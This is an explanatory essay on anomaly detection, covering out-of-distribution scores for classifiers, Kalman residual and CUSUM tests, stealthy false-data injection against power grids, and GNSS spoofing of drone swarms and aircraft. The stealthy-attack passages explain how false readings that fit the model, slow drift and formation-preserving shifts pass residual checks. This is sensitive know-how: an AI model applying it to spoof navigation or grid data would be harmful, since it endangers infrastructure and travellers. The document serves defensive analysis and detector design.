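Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, looked one step earlier in the network, at its features, the list of numbers $h(x)$ from which it computes the logits. They calculated the average features $\mu_c$ of each class $c$, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the features normally vary and how they vary together. Their score uses the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

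$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\left(h(x)-\mu_c\right)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \left(h(x)-\mu_c\right)$$

The Mahalanobis score gives a deviation more weight in directions where the training data vary little. In a test on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of familiar pictures, the score flagged 55 per cent of pictures of house numbers, compared with 32 per cent for the top softmax probability. Adjusting each input slightly and using features from several layers raised the Mahalanobis score's rate to 96 per cent.

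### What good grades hide

Besides the AUROC, researchers often report FPR95, the share of unfamiliar inputs that are accepted as familiar when 95 per cent of familiar inputs are accepted. If the goal is to flag unfamiliar inputs, FPR95 is the miss rate at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

AUROC and FPR95 can give very different impressions of the same score, because AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that no operator would choose. Across six test sets, Liu and colleagues found that the top softmax probability had an average AUROC of 0.909, which looks good, but a poor average FPR95 of 51 per cent. The energy score raised the AUROC only to 0.919 but cut the FPR95 to 33 per cent.

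Neither figure reflects how rare unfamiliar inputs are. If one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, a detector with an FPR95 of 33 per cent that checks a million inputs will catch 67 of the 100 unfamiliar ones but also flag about 50,000 familiar ones. Only about one flag in 750 will be correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that the AUROC is not ideal when one kind of input is far more common than the other. Some benchmarks hide this problem. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) notes that real anomalies are usually very rare but make up more than half of the test data in some collections.

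An AUROC also applies only to the pair of datasets it was measured on. One of Hendrycks and Gimpel's networks labelled parts of speech in newspaper text. The AUROC for distinguishing that text from tweets was 0.80, but it was only 0.61 for blogs, which are closer to newspaper prose.

### What a classifier's doubt measures

Li and colleagues argue that improving scores of this kind will not solve the problem, because a classifier learns only what it needs to tell its own classes apart. One that distinguishes cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane has a feature that dogs have and cats lack. A low softmax probability means that the classifier is unsure which of its classes to choose, and a large feature distance means that the input is unusual in the features the network learned for making that choice. An input that belongs to none of the classes may produce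 neither a low probability nor a large distance.

In a small experiment, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks classified them with 95 per cent accuracy. When it was then given dogs, their features nearly overlapped with those of the cats, since nothing in the training had required the network to separate the two. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537 at detecting the dogs, barely better than chance.

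Networks trained on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, had the same weakness to a lesser degree. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of pictures labeled as familiar or unfamiliar, though no real detector would have those labels. Even this classifier could not separate the two groups cleanly on the harder datasets. They call the remaining errors irreducible, although a more flexible classifier might have avoided some. The Mahalanobis score improved by more than ten percentage points on average when they kept only the most informative directions in the features. But the best directions differed from one unfamiliar dataset to the next, so a developer could not choose them beforehand.

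The networks' uncertainty was a poor guide to whether a picture was unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier has good reason to be unsure about them even though they are familiar. The uncertainty scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar pictures with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of the classes, as about ordinary ImageNet photographs. Across 14 networks and three unfamiliar datasets, a threshold on the top softmax probability that accepted 95 per cent of familiar pictures also accepted an average of 66.5 per cent of unfamiliar ones (the FPR95).

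Li and colleagues found the same with text. BART, a 2020 language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, failed to flag as unfamiliar at least 95 per cent of the sentence pairs in a dataset based on image captions. These pairs pose the same task, however, and there is no obvious reason for a system to reject new material if it can still do the task. Li and colleagues urge developers to decide whether they want a system to cope with such a change or to report it.

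### Repairs that fell short

Adding the softmax and Mahalanobis scores helped on some datasets but not on others. Outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to give uncertain predictions on an assortment of other pictures, helped more. It improved detection of most new classes in Li and colleagues' tests, and Liu and colleagues had already used a related method to cut their average FPR95 to 3.3 per cent. But outlier exposure depends on training outliers that resemble the unfamiliar inputs the classifier later receives. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10 per cent on altered pictures of its own classes.

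An extra class for "anything else" had a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed to put hamsters and mice there, because they have more in common with porcupines than with cups or skyscrapers.

Another remedy is to measure uncertainty about the network's parameters, for example by training several networks and comparing their answers. This uncertainty shrinks with more training data, even though the world still contains just as many unfamiliar things. In one test, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as the training set grew.

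Detection improved only slowly with scale. On a difficult set of new classes, the FPR95 of the softmax score fell from 83 per cent for a small network to 56 per cent for a very large one pretrained on internet images. Some other networks detected these classes much better, but their pretraining data included the collection the pictures came from, so the pictures weren't really unfamiliar.

Generative models do not escape either. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input came from elsewhere depend on the ratio

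$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{elsewhere})}{p(x \mid \text{familiar source})}$$

and a model of the familiar data supplies only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar data from a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar data from one centred on 2, both with a spread of 1. Scoring by the exact density of the familiar data gives an AUROC of about 0.855. It treats −2 as being just as suspicious as 2, although −2 is about 400 times as probable under the familiar curve as under the unfamiliar one. A badly wrong model, centred far below zero, simply ranks low values as more familiar than high ones, and its AUROC approaches 0.921, the best possible. So a more accurate model of familiar data can be a worse detector.

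*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) proposes a score based on how far an input is from the points at which the classifier would change its answer. The paper reports that this score separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs better than earlier estimates of that distance, but the score still describes a choice among known classes. Li and colleagues want methods that estimate the probability that an input came from outside the training distribution, which requires some idea of what inputs from outside it are like.

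### What familiar data alone can teach

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when a detector can learn its task from familiar examples only. Their longer paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), sets out the definition. A procedure $A$ receives a set $S$ of $n$ familiar examples and produces a detector $A(S)$. Its risk $R_D$ is its average loss on a mixture $D$ of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The task is learnable if, for every mixture in some agreed collection,

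$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_h R_D(h)\right] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0$$

In words, with enough examples the detector must come close to the best available detector $h$.

They proved that this is impossible if the collection includes every mixture. The main obstacle is overlap, where the familiar and unfamiliar sources can produce the same input. The best response to such an input depends on how often unfamiliar inputs occur (the prior odds, in Bayesian terms), which can't be learned from any number of familiar examples.

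Learning can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. For a standard type of neural network, with no further restriction on the mixtures, the task is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The positive results require other conditions, such as a limited number of familiar distributions combined with a detector that can do nearly as well as possible on familiar and unfamiliar inputs at once. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere, but that detection is learnable for images when the unfamiliar ones differ clearly in content and style.

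Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find these results too pessimistic because detectors work reasonably well in practice. They relax the definition of learnability so that the number of examples needed may differ from one problem to another, and several negative results become positive. More data then helps in more cases, though it still cannot help a detector tell a false input from an identical true one.

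### Familiar but false, strange but true

A perfect OOD detector would still be a poor plausibility check. Suppose engineers had trained one on the launch counts that Oko reported before September 1983, and these had all been test launches of one or two missiles. The detector would give the false alarm, which showed five missiles, a somewhat high anomaly score, and would give a real first strike of hundreds a far higher one. Petrov judged the report by an attacker's aims, so he would have found five missiles less plausible than hundreds.

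A detector that worked on the raw sensor images might have done better, since the glint may have been unlike anything the satellites had recorded before. The light of several hundred missile engines would also have been unlike earlier images, so a flag would have been a good reason to look again but would not have shown whether the cause was glint or missiles.

Spoofed inputs may not even be flagged as unfamiliar, because a false signal that matches genuine ones creates the overlap that makes detection unlearnable. If an adversary records a real missile track and plays it back to the sensor, the copy can be identical to an item in the training data, and any score computed from the signal alone will be the same for both.

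Unfamiliar inputs are often true. Ren and colleagues cite estimates that 60 to 80 per cent of genomic sequences belong to bacteria not yet identified. A laboratory that discarded every unfamiliar sequence as an error would also discard real data from these bacteria.

A familiar kind of input can also be wrong at a particular moment. A ferry's navigation system has received positions in its home harbour thousands of times, so another one will look familiar. But if the ferry was 40 kilometres out at sea a minute ago, the position is false, and the system can detect this only by predicting where the ferry should be now.

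## Comparing readings with a physical prediction

The ferry's navigation system can make that prediction from the last position, speed and heading, and then compare it with the new reading.

Navigation systems, power grids and industrial plants use a residual test to compare readings with a physical prediction. The system's world model, usually a set of physical equations, predicts the next reading. The system subtracts this prediction from the actual reading to get the residual, scales the residual by the normal expected error, and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. In statistical terms, this is a predictive check on a single reading.

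### The Kalman filter and the chi-squared test

The predictions often come from a Kalman filter, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of a system's state, such as its position and velocity. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) gives the usual assumptions:

$$x_{k+1} = Fx_k + Gu_k + v_k, \qquad y_k = Cx_k + \eta_k$$

Here $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ the commands to the system and $y_k$ the sensor readings. The matrices $F$, $G$ and $C$ describe how the state evolves by itself, how commands change it and how the sensors measure it. The terms $v_k$ and $\eta_k$ are random disturbances.

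At each step the filter moves its estimate forward with the first equation and works out what the sensors should read. The residual is

$$r_k = y_k - C\hat{x}_{k|k-1}$$

where $\hat{x}_{k|k-1}$ is the estimate based on readings up to the previous step. The filter then corrects its estimate in proportion to the residual. The correction is large if the sensors are precise compared with the prediction, and small if they are not.

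The chi-squared test turns the residuals of all the sensors into one score:

$$z_k = r_k^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}r_k$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how large the residuals normally are and how they vary together. If the model is right and the errors are Gaussian, $z_k$ has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per sensor reading, so the operator can calculate the false alarm rate for any threshold. *Optimal Attack Strategies Subject to Detection Constraints Against Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) calls the combination of Kalman filter, controller and chi-squared detector a standard model for a system under attack.

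Take a receiver for GNSS, the satellite navigation systems that include GPS and Galileo. Suppose it reports two position coordinates, and the residual in each has an independent standard error of 5 m. The score is then

$$z = \left(\frac{r_1}{5}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{r_2}{5}\right)^2$$

and the threshold for a 1 per cent false-alarm rate is 9.21. A 20 m jump in one coordinate scores 16 and sets off the alarm. A 5 m error scores 1 and passes, as it should, since about 61 per cent of genuine readings score higher than that.

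If the receiver reports once a second, a 1 per cent false-alarm rate means 36 false alarms an hour. *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025) therefore sets the threshold by the desired average time between false alarms. To average one false alarm a day, the threshold in this example would be 22.7, and the 20 m jump would go undetected.

An alarm shows only that the reading and the prediction disagree. A sharp turn that the filter did not predict can produce the same residual as a false signal, so somebody still has to find out which one caused the alarm.

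### Small errors that accumulate

The chi-squared test treats every reading separately, so it is good at catching sudden jumps but poor at catching small, persistent errors. For example, a constant offset of 5 m in one coordinate raises the chance of an alarm at each reading from 1 per cent to only about 4 per cent.

CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the evidence over time. In its simplest form, for errors in one direction,

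$$S_k = \max\left(0,\; S_{k-1} + \frac{r_k}{\sigma} - b\right)$$

and the alarm sounds when $S_k$ exceeds a limit $h$. Here $\sigma$ is the standard error, and $b$ is an allowance that keeps pulling the sum back towards zero. With $b = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, a genuine reading lowers the running total by 0.5 on average (until it reaches zero), while a reading with the 5 m offset raises it by 0.5. The alarm then comes after about ten readings, and false alarms occur about once in 900 readings.

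This calculation assumes that the false readings don't affect the prediction, but a Kalman filter adjusts its predictions towards whatever readings it accepts. Once it has absorbed the 5 m offset, the residual shrinks again, and the sum may never reach the limit. An attacker can exploit this by increasing the offset slowly. If the offset grows by 2 cm each second, far less than the normal error of 5 m, the reported position is wrong by 12 m after ten minutes.

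### False readings that obey the model

In a power grid, the control centre works out the state of the network from more meter readings than there are unknowns. The surplus makes a residual test possible, because the readings have to be consistent with one another. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, studied the linear approximation that engineers often use:

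$$z = Hx + e, \qquad \hat{x} = (H^{\top}WH)^{-1}H^{\top}Wz$$

Here $z$ is the list of meter readings, $x$ the state of the grid and $e$ the meter errors. The layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines determine the matrix $H$, and $W$ gives more weight to precise meters. The control centre raises an alarm if the residual $z - H\hat{x}$ is too large.

Suppose that an attacker adds $Hc$ to the readings, where $c$ is any change in the state. The estimate then moves by exactly $c$, and the new residual is

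$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

The residual is the same as before. If the original readings passed the test, so will the false ones, however large $c$ is.

For example, suppose a main water pipe carries 100 litres a minute and splits into branches that carry 60 and 40. If someone adds 20 to the reading of one branch, the readings no longer balance. If they instead add 10 to the reading of each branch and 20 to that of the main, the meters read 120, 70 and 50, which is a possible flow but not the real one.

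Engineers already had methods for handling related errors in several meters, but Liu, Ning and Reiter pointed out that these methods all relied on bad readings producing a large residual. They also stressed that the attacker has to know the grid's configuration, which is hard to obtain, and control some of the meters. In simulations of a test grid with 1,122 meters, however, controlling ten was usually enough to put a chosen error into one state variable.

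*Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) shows that the same limit applies to real grids, even though they are not linear. The readings that the laws of power flow allow form a curved surface in the space of all possible readings, and the residual measures the distance from that surface. A false set of readings that lies elsewhere on the surface therefore has a residual of zero.

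In simulations of six test grids, Xiao and Weng also found that past measurements and the general form of the power-flow equations were enough to produce such readings, without detailed knowledge of the particular grid. The false readings passed the chi-squared test at least as often as genuine ones are supposed to. They passed even more often when checked by a learned detector, which flags readings that a neural network cannot reconstruct well.

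### The theory of stealthy attacks

A stealthy attack is a false signal designed to keep the residual below the alarm threshold. *Application of the unified control and detection framework* (2021) gives a general form for such attacks on control systems and calls them kernel attacks. In mathematics, the kernel of an operation is the set of inputs it turns into zero. The attacker may alter both the commands and the sensor readings, and if the two changes fit the system's equations, they cancel out in the residual.

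Random noise makes it less clear what counts as a hidden attack. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) calls an attack strictly stealthy if no detector can do better than a random guess at deciding whether it is happening. A weaker category, ε-stealthy, allows the attack to leave some evidence. If a detector must catch such an attack with a given probability, its false-alarm probability can fall at an exponential rate no greater than ε as readings accumulate. Both definitions cover every possible detector that uses the same readings, so a better algorithm cannot overcome these limits.

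Whether an attack can be hidden also depends on what the defender's model includes. In the continuous-time model of *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026), attacks that only falsify sensor readings are always detectable from the residuals, while attacks that act on the system itself may not be. This is consistent with the result on power grids, where the test compares meter readings from a single moment, without a prediction from the past that could expose the false state.

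*Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (Park and Yoo, 2026) cites two earlier results on how much harm a hidden attack can do. Khazraei, Meng and Pajic proved in 2024 that stealthy false GPS signals can drive a single vehicle arbitrarily far off course. Murguia and Ruths showed in 2016 that for some control systems, the damage from an undetected attacker has a limit that can be calculated. Operators of those systems can at least check whether the worst undetected attack would be tolerable.

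### A swarm that moves together

GNSS spoofing, which has misled real aircraft and ships, is harder to hide from a group of drones than from a single one. The drones can measure the distances between them by radio and compare these with the distances between the positions their GNSS receivers report. If a spoofer shifts one drone's reported position, the two sets of distances no longer match.

Park and Yoo examined what happens when a false signal shifts every drone by the same amount. If drones $i$ and $j$ report positions $z_i$ and $z_j$, and the spoofer adds the same offset $b$ to both, then

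$$(z_i + b) - (z_j + b) = z_i - z_j$$

As long as the drones stay in formation, all the reported distances between them are correct wherever they are, so a detector that uses only relative positions cannot detect an error in the formation's location.

The simulated tests mostly used eight drones 5 m apart and a shift that began 20 seconds into an 80-second run. A cooperative detector from an earlier study flagged the shift in one of 60 runs, or 1.7 per cent, although its threshold allowed 5 per cent false alarms. That difference could easily be chance in so few runs, but the detector was no more likely to raise an alarm during an attack than without one.

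An independent reference, such as a radio beacon at a known place or a camera that recognises landmarks, changes this. Some of the drones had such a reference, which Park and Yoo call an anchor. The table gives the AUROC (where 0.5 is chance) of four detectors for shifts at different speeds.

| What the detector compares | 2 cm/s | 5 cm/s | 20 cm/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported positions with measured distances | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
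| The same, with an approximation of the cooperative detector | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Reported positions with the anchors | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reported positions with the anchors and measured distances | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Even with anchors, a slow enough shift escapes detection, because an anchor can drift too. Suppose an anchor's error grows at up to $\gamma$ cm per second over a flight of length $T$. With no attack, the gap between the anchor and the GNSS position can reach $\gamma T$, so the alarm threshold must be at least that high. Now a spoofer starts a shift of speed $v$ at time $t_s$. In the worst case the anchor drifts in the same direction and hides part of the shift, so the gap at the end of the flight is only $v(T - t_s) - \gamma T$. This exceeds the threshold if

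$$v > \frac{2\gamma}{1 - t_s/T}$$

For the 80-second runs, the formula predicts a detection floor of 2.67 cm per second when the anchor drifts at 1 cm per second. The floor measured in simulations matched the formula plus a constant for the anchor's random noise. It was about $2.66\gamma + 1.3$ cm per second, though this estimate came from only five levels of drift. For $\gamma = 1$, the measured floor is almost 4 cm per second, so a spoofer just below it could move the swarm by nearly 2.4 m in the remaining minute without setting off the alarm.

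The formula applies only to shifts of constant speed and to a detector that tests each moment separately. CUSUM could often detect the start of the attack, even when the anchor's drift kept the simpler test from detecting the shift. But if the drift and the attack start together and grow in the same way, no detector can distinguish them using these data.

Anchors also make it possible to calculate the drones' true positions. In a simulation with autopilot software, a shift of 20 cm per second moved eight drones about 10.1 m off course, and none of their built-in alarms went off in 20 runs. Four of the drones had anchors, and the method used these and the measured distances to locate the other four with a median error of 0.39 m. It still worked when a quarter of the anchors gave false information but failed when half of them did.

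### What an onboard monitor could detect

Comparisons between drones miss a shift common to all of them, but each drone also has inertial sensors, which measure its own motion and do not depend on GNSS. Park and Yoo therefore built a monitor that analysed each drone's Kalman residuals after the flight. It caught the common shift in 20 of 20 runs at each of four speeds between 2 and 20 cm per second. The evidence was already on board during the flight, but the autopilot's own check raised no alarm.

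The monitor also raised a false alarm in one of ten runs without an attack, twice the intended rate, though ten runs are too few to measure this well. When the shifts were slower, it detected ten of ten at 1 cm per second but only one of ten at both 0.5 and 0.25 cm per second, the same as its false alarm rate. The common shift is therefore undetectable in principle only to a detector that relies on relative positions. An ordinary residual test can detect it above some minimum speed but cannot recover the drones' true positions.

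A perfectly common shift is also an idealisation. Park and Yoo cite a result that one transmitter can preserve a formation exactly for at most nine receivers. A larger swarm requires a method like GNSS-WASP, a published technique that uses a separate transmitter for each satellite. In hardware tests it preserved distances only approximately, but when Park and Yoo scaled its errors down to drones 5 m apart, the distance check flagged only 7 per cent of runs.

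### Finding the transmitters by parallax

In *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax*, Park and Yoo (2026) looked for traces of such an attack in the raw signals that the receivers use to compute their positions. A real satellite is about 20,000 km away, so its signal reaches all the drones from practically the same direction. Signals from a transmitter 5 km away arrive from directions that differ by about one degree across a swarm 90 m wide, a difference called parallax.

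Parallax changes when the signal arrives. A drone at distance $q$ from the centre of the swarm, measured across the line of sight, receives the signal as if it had travelled an extra

$$\frac{q^2}{2d}$$

where $d$ is the distance to the transmitter. At the edge of the swarm this is 20 cm for a transmitter at 5 km and less than a millimetre for a satellite. The attacker can delay the signal, but the delay is the same for every drone and leaves the differences between them unchanged.

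The test first removes everything that the receivers' clocks, the attacker's delays and the drones' motion could explain. It then measures how well the remainder fits a nearby source. The residual is thus compared with an explicit alternative hypothesis, as Bayes' rule also requires, and that alternative comes from geometry instead of from examples of attacks.

The simulations used 16 drones, real satellite orbits and a false-alarm rate of about one in 500 for each ten-second window. In straight flight, the test detected the attack in 13 to 60 per cent of windows, depending on where the satellites were. The countermeasure proposed with GNSS-WASP detected it in at most 5 per cent. When the swarm turned in formation, the drones moved at different velocities, and the parallax also changed the Doppler shift, the change in a signal's frequency due to motion. With receivers that measured this shift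 precisely, the test detected the attack in every window.

The result for straight flight depends on receiver errors being independent from one second to the next. Real errors can persist for several seconds, which makes them resemble the constant pattern that parallax produces. With such errors, detection fell to between 0 and 12 per cent in straight flight but stayed at 100 per cent during a turn with precise Doppler measurements.

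Slow drift did not help the attacker, because the trace depends on the distance to the transmitters, not on how far the attacker has moved the swarm. When a spoofer increased the offset by 1 m per second, a turning swarm with precise Doppler raised the alarm after 1.5 seconds. This test, too, cannot detect an exact common shift, but producing one would require transmitters as far away as the satellites.

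Neither swarm study used a real drone or a transmitted signal. The algebra of the common shift doesn't need a field test, but the detection rates do, especially because they depend so much on how receiver errors behave.

### Whether learned detectors do better

A learned detector can detect attacks that a residual test misses. Adding $Hc$ to a grid's readings leaves the residual unchanged, but the altered readings may describe a state the grid is rarely in. In *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) trained three types of classifier on normal readings and attacks of this kind. All three scored at least 0.96 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

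The same classifiers did badly on attacks that neural networks had generated from past readings. Across three attack methods and two test grids, one classifier scored 0 every time, and the best scored between 0.52 and 0.69. The classifiers had learned what the old attacks looked like, which helped little in detecting new ones.

In *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection*, Zelinka, Kost and Hrúz (2025) trained networks on more than 67,000 simulated sequences of satellite navigation measurements. The best network misclassified 0.16 per cent of the test data. Its error rate was 0.31 per cent for attacks that moved the position gradually and 0.03 per cent for sudden ones, so slow drift was harder for a learned detector as well. But the test attacks came from the same generator as the training attacks, and the paper does not compare the networks with a hand-built residual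 test. Such a detector can transfer badly to other data. *Meta-Learning Based Radio Frequency Fingerprinting for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) reports that an earlier network was only 44 per cent accurate on a different dataset.

Learning has helped detect slow drift in at least one case. *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (2025) concerns drones controlled by an agent that has learned to estimate how good each possible action is. The detector monitors these estimates for a sudden change, instead of the position readings. It detected gradual attacks early, while conventional detectors missed them.

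On data from industrial plants, neural networks have no clear advantage over simpler detectors. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) compares detectors on datasets including SWaT and WADI, which are recordings from a water treatment testbed and a water distribution testbed. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which readings usually vary together, had an AUROC of 0.921 on SWaT, against 0.918 and 0.899 for two neural networks. On WADI it scored 0.849, between the networks' 0.871 and 0.835. The networks had higher F1 scores than principal component analysis on SWaT and lower ones on WADI.

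*Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) found much the same. On SWaT, its score, a formula applied to the residuals, was slightly more precise than the deep network TranAD but caught slightly fewer attacks. Three of the 15 attacks in WADI changed the readings by less than one standard deviation of the normal noise, which limits how well any detector can do without examples of attacks.

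Learned detectors appear to do worse on real equipment than in simulations. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on a real facility with circulating liquid sodium, limiting false alarms to 0.1 per cent. In the simulation, the classical detectors caught 100 per cent of disturbances in six of the seven categories, while the neural detectors caught 89 per cent or more in only two. On data from the real facility, detection rates fell unevenly, and the neural detectors had the lowest rates.

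Physical knowledge helps detectors distinguish normal changes from impossible ones. In *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026), two general-purpose learned detectors often raised false alarms when electricity demand varied. A detector built on the grid's network structure consistently identified the period of the attack. This result does not contradict Xiao and Weng, because the false readings were detectable only to the extent that they did not fit the physics perfectly.

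### Readings that fit too well

Liu, Wu and Liu found an unexpected weakness in false readings generated by neural networks. The residuals are too small, with a typical chi-squared score between 4 and 44 times lower than that of genuine readings. Real meters are noisy, but a network trained to minimise its average squared error does best by predicting the average reading, so it reproduces the regular patterns in the data and leaves out much of the noise.

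The usual test raises an alarm only when the score is high, and it caught at most 5 per cent of these attacks. The remedy is to add a lower threshold:

$$J < \tau_{\text{lo}} \quad \text{or} \quad J > \tau_{\text{hi}}$$

where $J$ is the chi-squared score, and the two thresholds mark off the lowest and highest 2.5 per cent of genuine scores. This caught between 89 and 99 per cent of the attacks, with about 4 per cent false alarms. It needs no examples of attacks and almost no extra computation. It works for the same reason as the typicality test for images, and it resembles Petrov's remark that the alert looked too good.

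Three standard learned outlier detectors, given the same residuals, flagged at most 6 per cent of the attacks. These detectors flag points far from the normal data, but the attacks' residuals lay unusually close to its centre. A classifier trained on 100 labelled examples each of normal and attacked readings did much better.

The lower threshold's detection rate fell to between 70 and 88 per cent with a different kind of meter noise. The threshold cannot detect the 2009 attack, which leaves the residual unchanged. Liu, Wu and Liu did not study attackers who know about the lower threshold and try to avoid it.

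### Attackers who adapt

A detector's score against a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of how well it will perform against an opponent who can change tactics. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) starts from this problem. Learned detectors can catch false readings that pass the residual test, but a further small change to those readings can hide them from the detector too.

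How much an attacker gains by adapting depends on what the detector measures. Against the anchor-based test for drones, a shift that started slowly and then accelerated took 5.7 times as long to detect as one at constant speed. Against the parallax test, the best transmitter placement the simulated attacker found reduced the evidence by only 1.8 per cent with 16 drones and by 8 to 42 per cent with four. The search was not exhaustive, so a cleverer attacker might do better, but the geometry leaves few options other than moving the transmitters farther away. The distance needed grows with the square of the swarm's width. In straight flight it was 3.4 to 5.6 km for a swarm 90 m wide and 42 to 65 km for one 300 m wide.

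Chen and colleagues propose a defence that changes over time. It uses a pool of neural networks, so that altered readings that deceive one network may not deceive the others. The operator also occasionally alters the electrical properties of some transmission lines, which changes $H$, and retrains the networks to match. False readings that satisfied the old equations may no longer satisfy the new ones.

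## Cross-checking independent sources on aircraft, ships and cars

An attacker who knows the equations and the alarm threshold still has to deceive every source the defender consults. Aircraft, ships and cars have independent references, as the simulated drones did with their beacons and landmark cameras. Crews have needed these references more since early 2022, when spoofing (imitating satellite signals) and jamming (drowning them out) became more common around conflict zones. Detecting a contradiction depends on who compares the sources and whether the sources can be wrong at the same time.

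### Terrain warnings at a safe height

A terrain warning system compares an aircraft's position and altitude with a stored map of the ground, and sounds a "pull up" warning if the flight path leads into a mountain. The position comes from satellite navigation (GNSS), so interference with the signal can affect these warnings. *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), a guide from IATA, the airlines' trade association, lists both false and missing "pull up" warnings among the effects.

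A false signal can place a cruising aircraft close to the ground, or over mountains that are really 200 km away, and the warning system then orders a climb even though the aircraft is at a safe height. If the signal instead places the aircraft over the sea, the map shows no obstacles, and the system gives no warning even if a mountain lies ahead. In both cases the system correctly processes a false position, just as Oko's software counted bright spots that were not missiles.

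Pilots train to obey a "pull up" warning at once, because they may have only seconds to react if it is real. But a sudden steep climb is dangerous if another aircraft is flying above. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks airlines to report climbs that crews made in response to false warnings without coordinating with air traffic control. The same interference can also disable the system that warns of nearby aircraft, according to IATA, so a crew may make the climb without that protection.

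After several false warnings over the same region, a crew has good reason to doubt the next one. But the warning is meant for times when pilots are wrong about where they are and have no time to investigate. Switching the system off to stop false warnings also stops the true ones. IATA lists the loss of terrain warnings among the effects that could lead to controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground.

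The danger can also continue after the interference ends. In data from about 370,000 flights, IATA found many cases in which a receiver took more than 30 minutes to recover. An airliner covers over 400 km in that time, so it may reach a mountainous airport while its terrain warnings are still unreliable.

### One false signal in several instruments

Aircraft crews can check their position without satellites in several ways. An inertial reference system measures the aircraft's accelerations and rotations and adds them up to estimate how far it has travelled. This estimate drifts, but no outside signal can falsify it. Radio beacons on the ground give a direction or a distance, pilots may recognise a coastline, and air traffic controllers can check the aircraft's position on radar. IATA advises crews to check their position with air traffic control before trying to diagnose a fault on board.

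Some of these sources are less independent than they look. Many aircraft use GNSS to correct the drift of their inertial system, and EASA lists shifts in such combined positions as a symptom of spoofing. Once a false GNSS position has shifted the inertial position, the two agree, for the same reason that a Kalman filter absorbs a slow offset. Aircraft also broadcast their GNSS position in a message called ADS-B, so a controller who sees only these broadcasts sees the false position too. Radar measures where the aircraft actually is.

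GNSS also supplies the time. The text-message link between pilots and controllers uses GPS time, so a false signal can shift the clock and cut off one way for pilots to ask for help.

Bayes' rule shows how much a second source is worth. Let $T$ be the scenario in which the GNSS position is true and $S$ the one in which it is spoofed, and let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be two reports that agree. The likelihood ratio is

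$$\frac{P(r_1, r_2 \mid T)}{P(r_1, r_2 \mid S)} = \frac{P(r_1 \mid T)}{P(r_1 \mid S)} \times \frac{P(r_2 \mid r_1, T)}{P(r_2 \mid r_1, S)}$$

The last factor is the amount by which the second report's agreement multiplies the odds that the position is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that radar would agree with a true position 99 per cent of the time and with a false one 1 per cent of the time. Its agreement then multiplies the odds by 99. If an inertial system corrected by GNSS would agree with a true position 99 per cent of the time and with a false one 90 per cent of the time, its agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.1. A copy of the first report multiplies them by 1, which leaves them unchanged.

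Whether two sources are independent therefore depends on the fault. Two GNSS receivers from different manufacturers protect a crew against a broken receiver but not against a false signal that reaches both. Receivers that combine GPS with Galileo and other systems are generally more reliable, but IATA questions how well they would withstand interference across all the frequencies these systems use.

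Some contradictions can be detected without a beacon or radar. An aircraft's airspeed might read 850 km/h while its GNSS receiver shows it standing still at an airport. Both readings can be right only if there is a headwind of 850 km/h, far stronger than any jet stream. EASA lists an abnormal difference between airspeed and ground speed as a sign of spoofing. The check works because the aircraft measures airspeed from air pressure rather than from GNSS signals.

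### Who notices in the air

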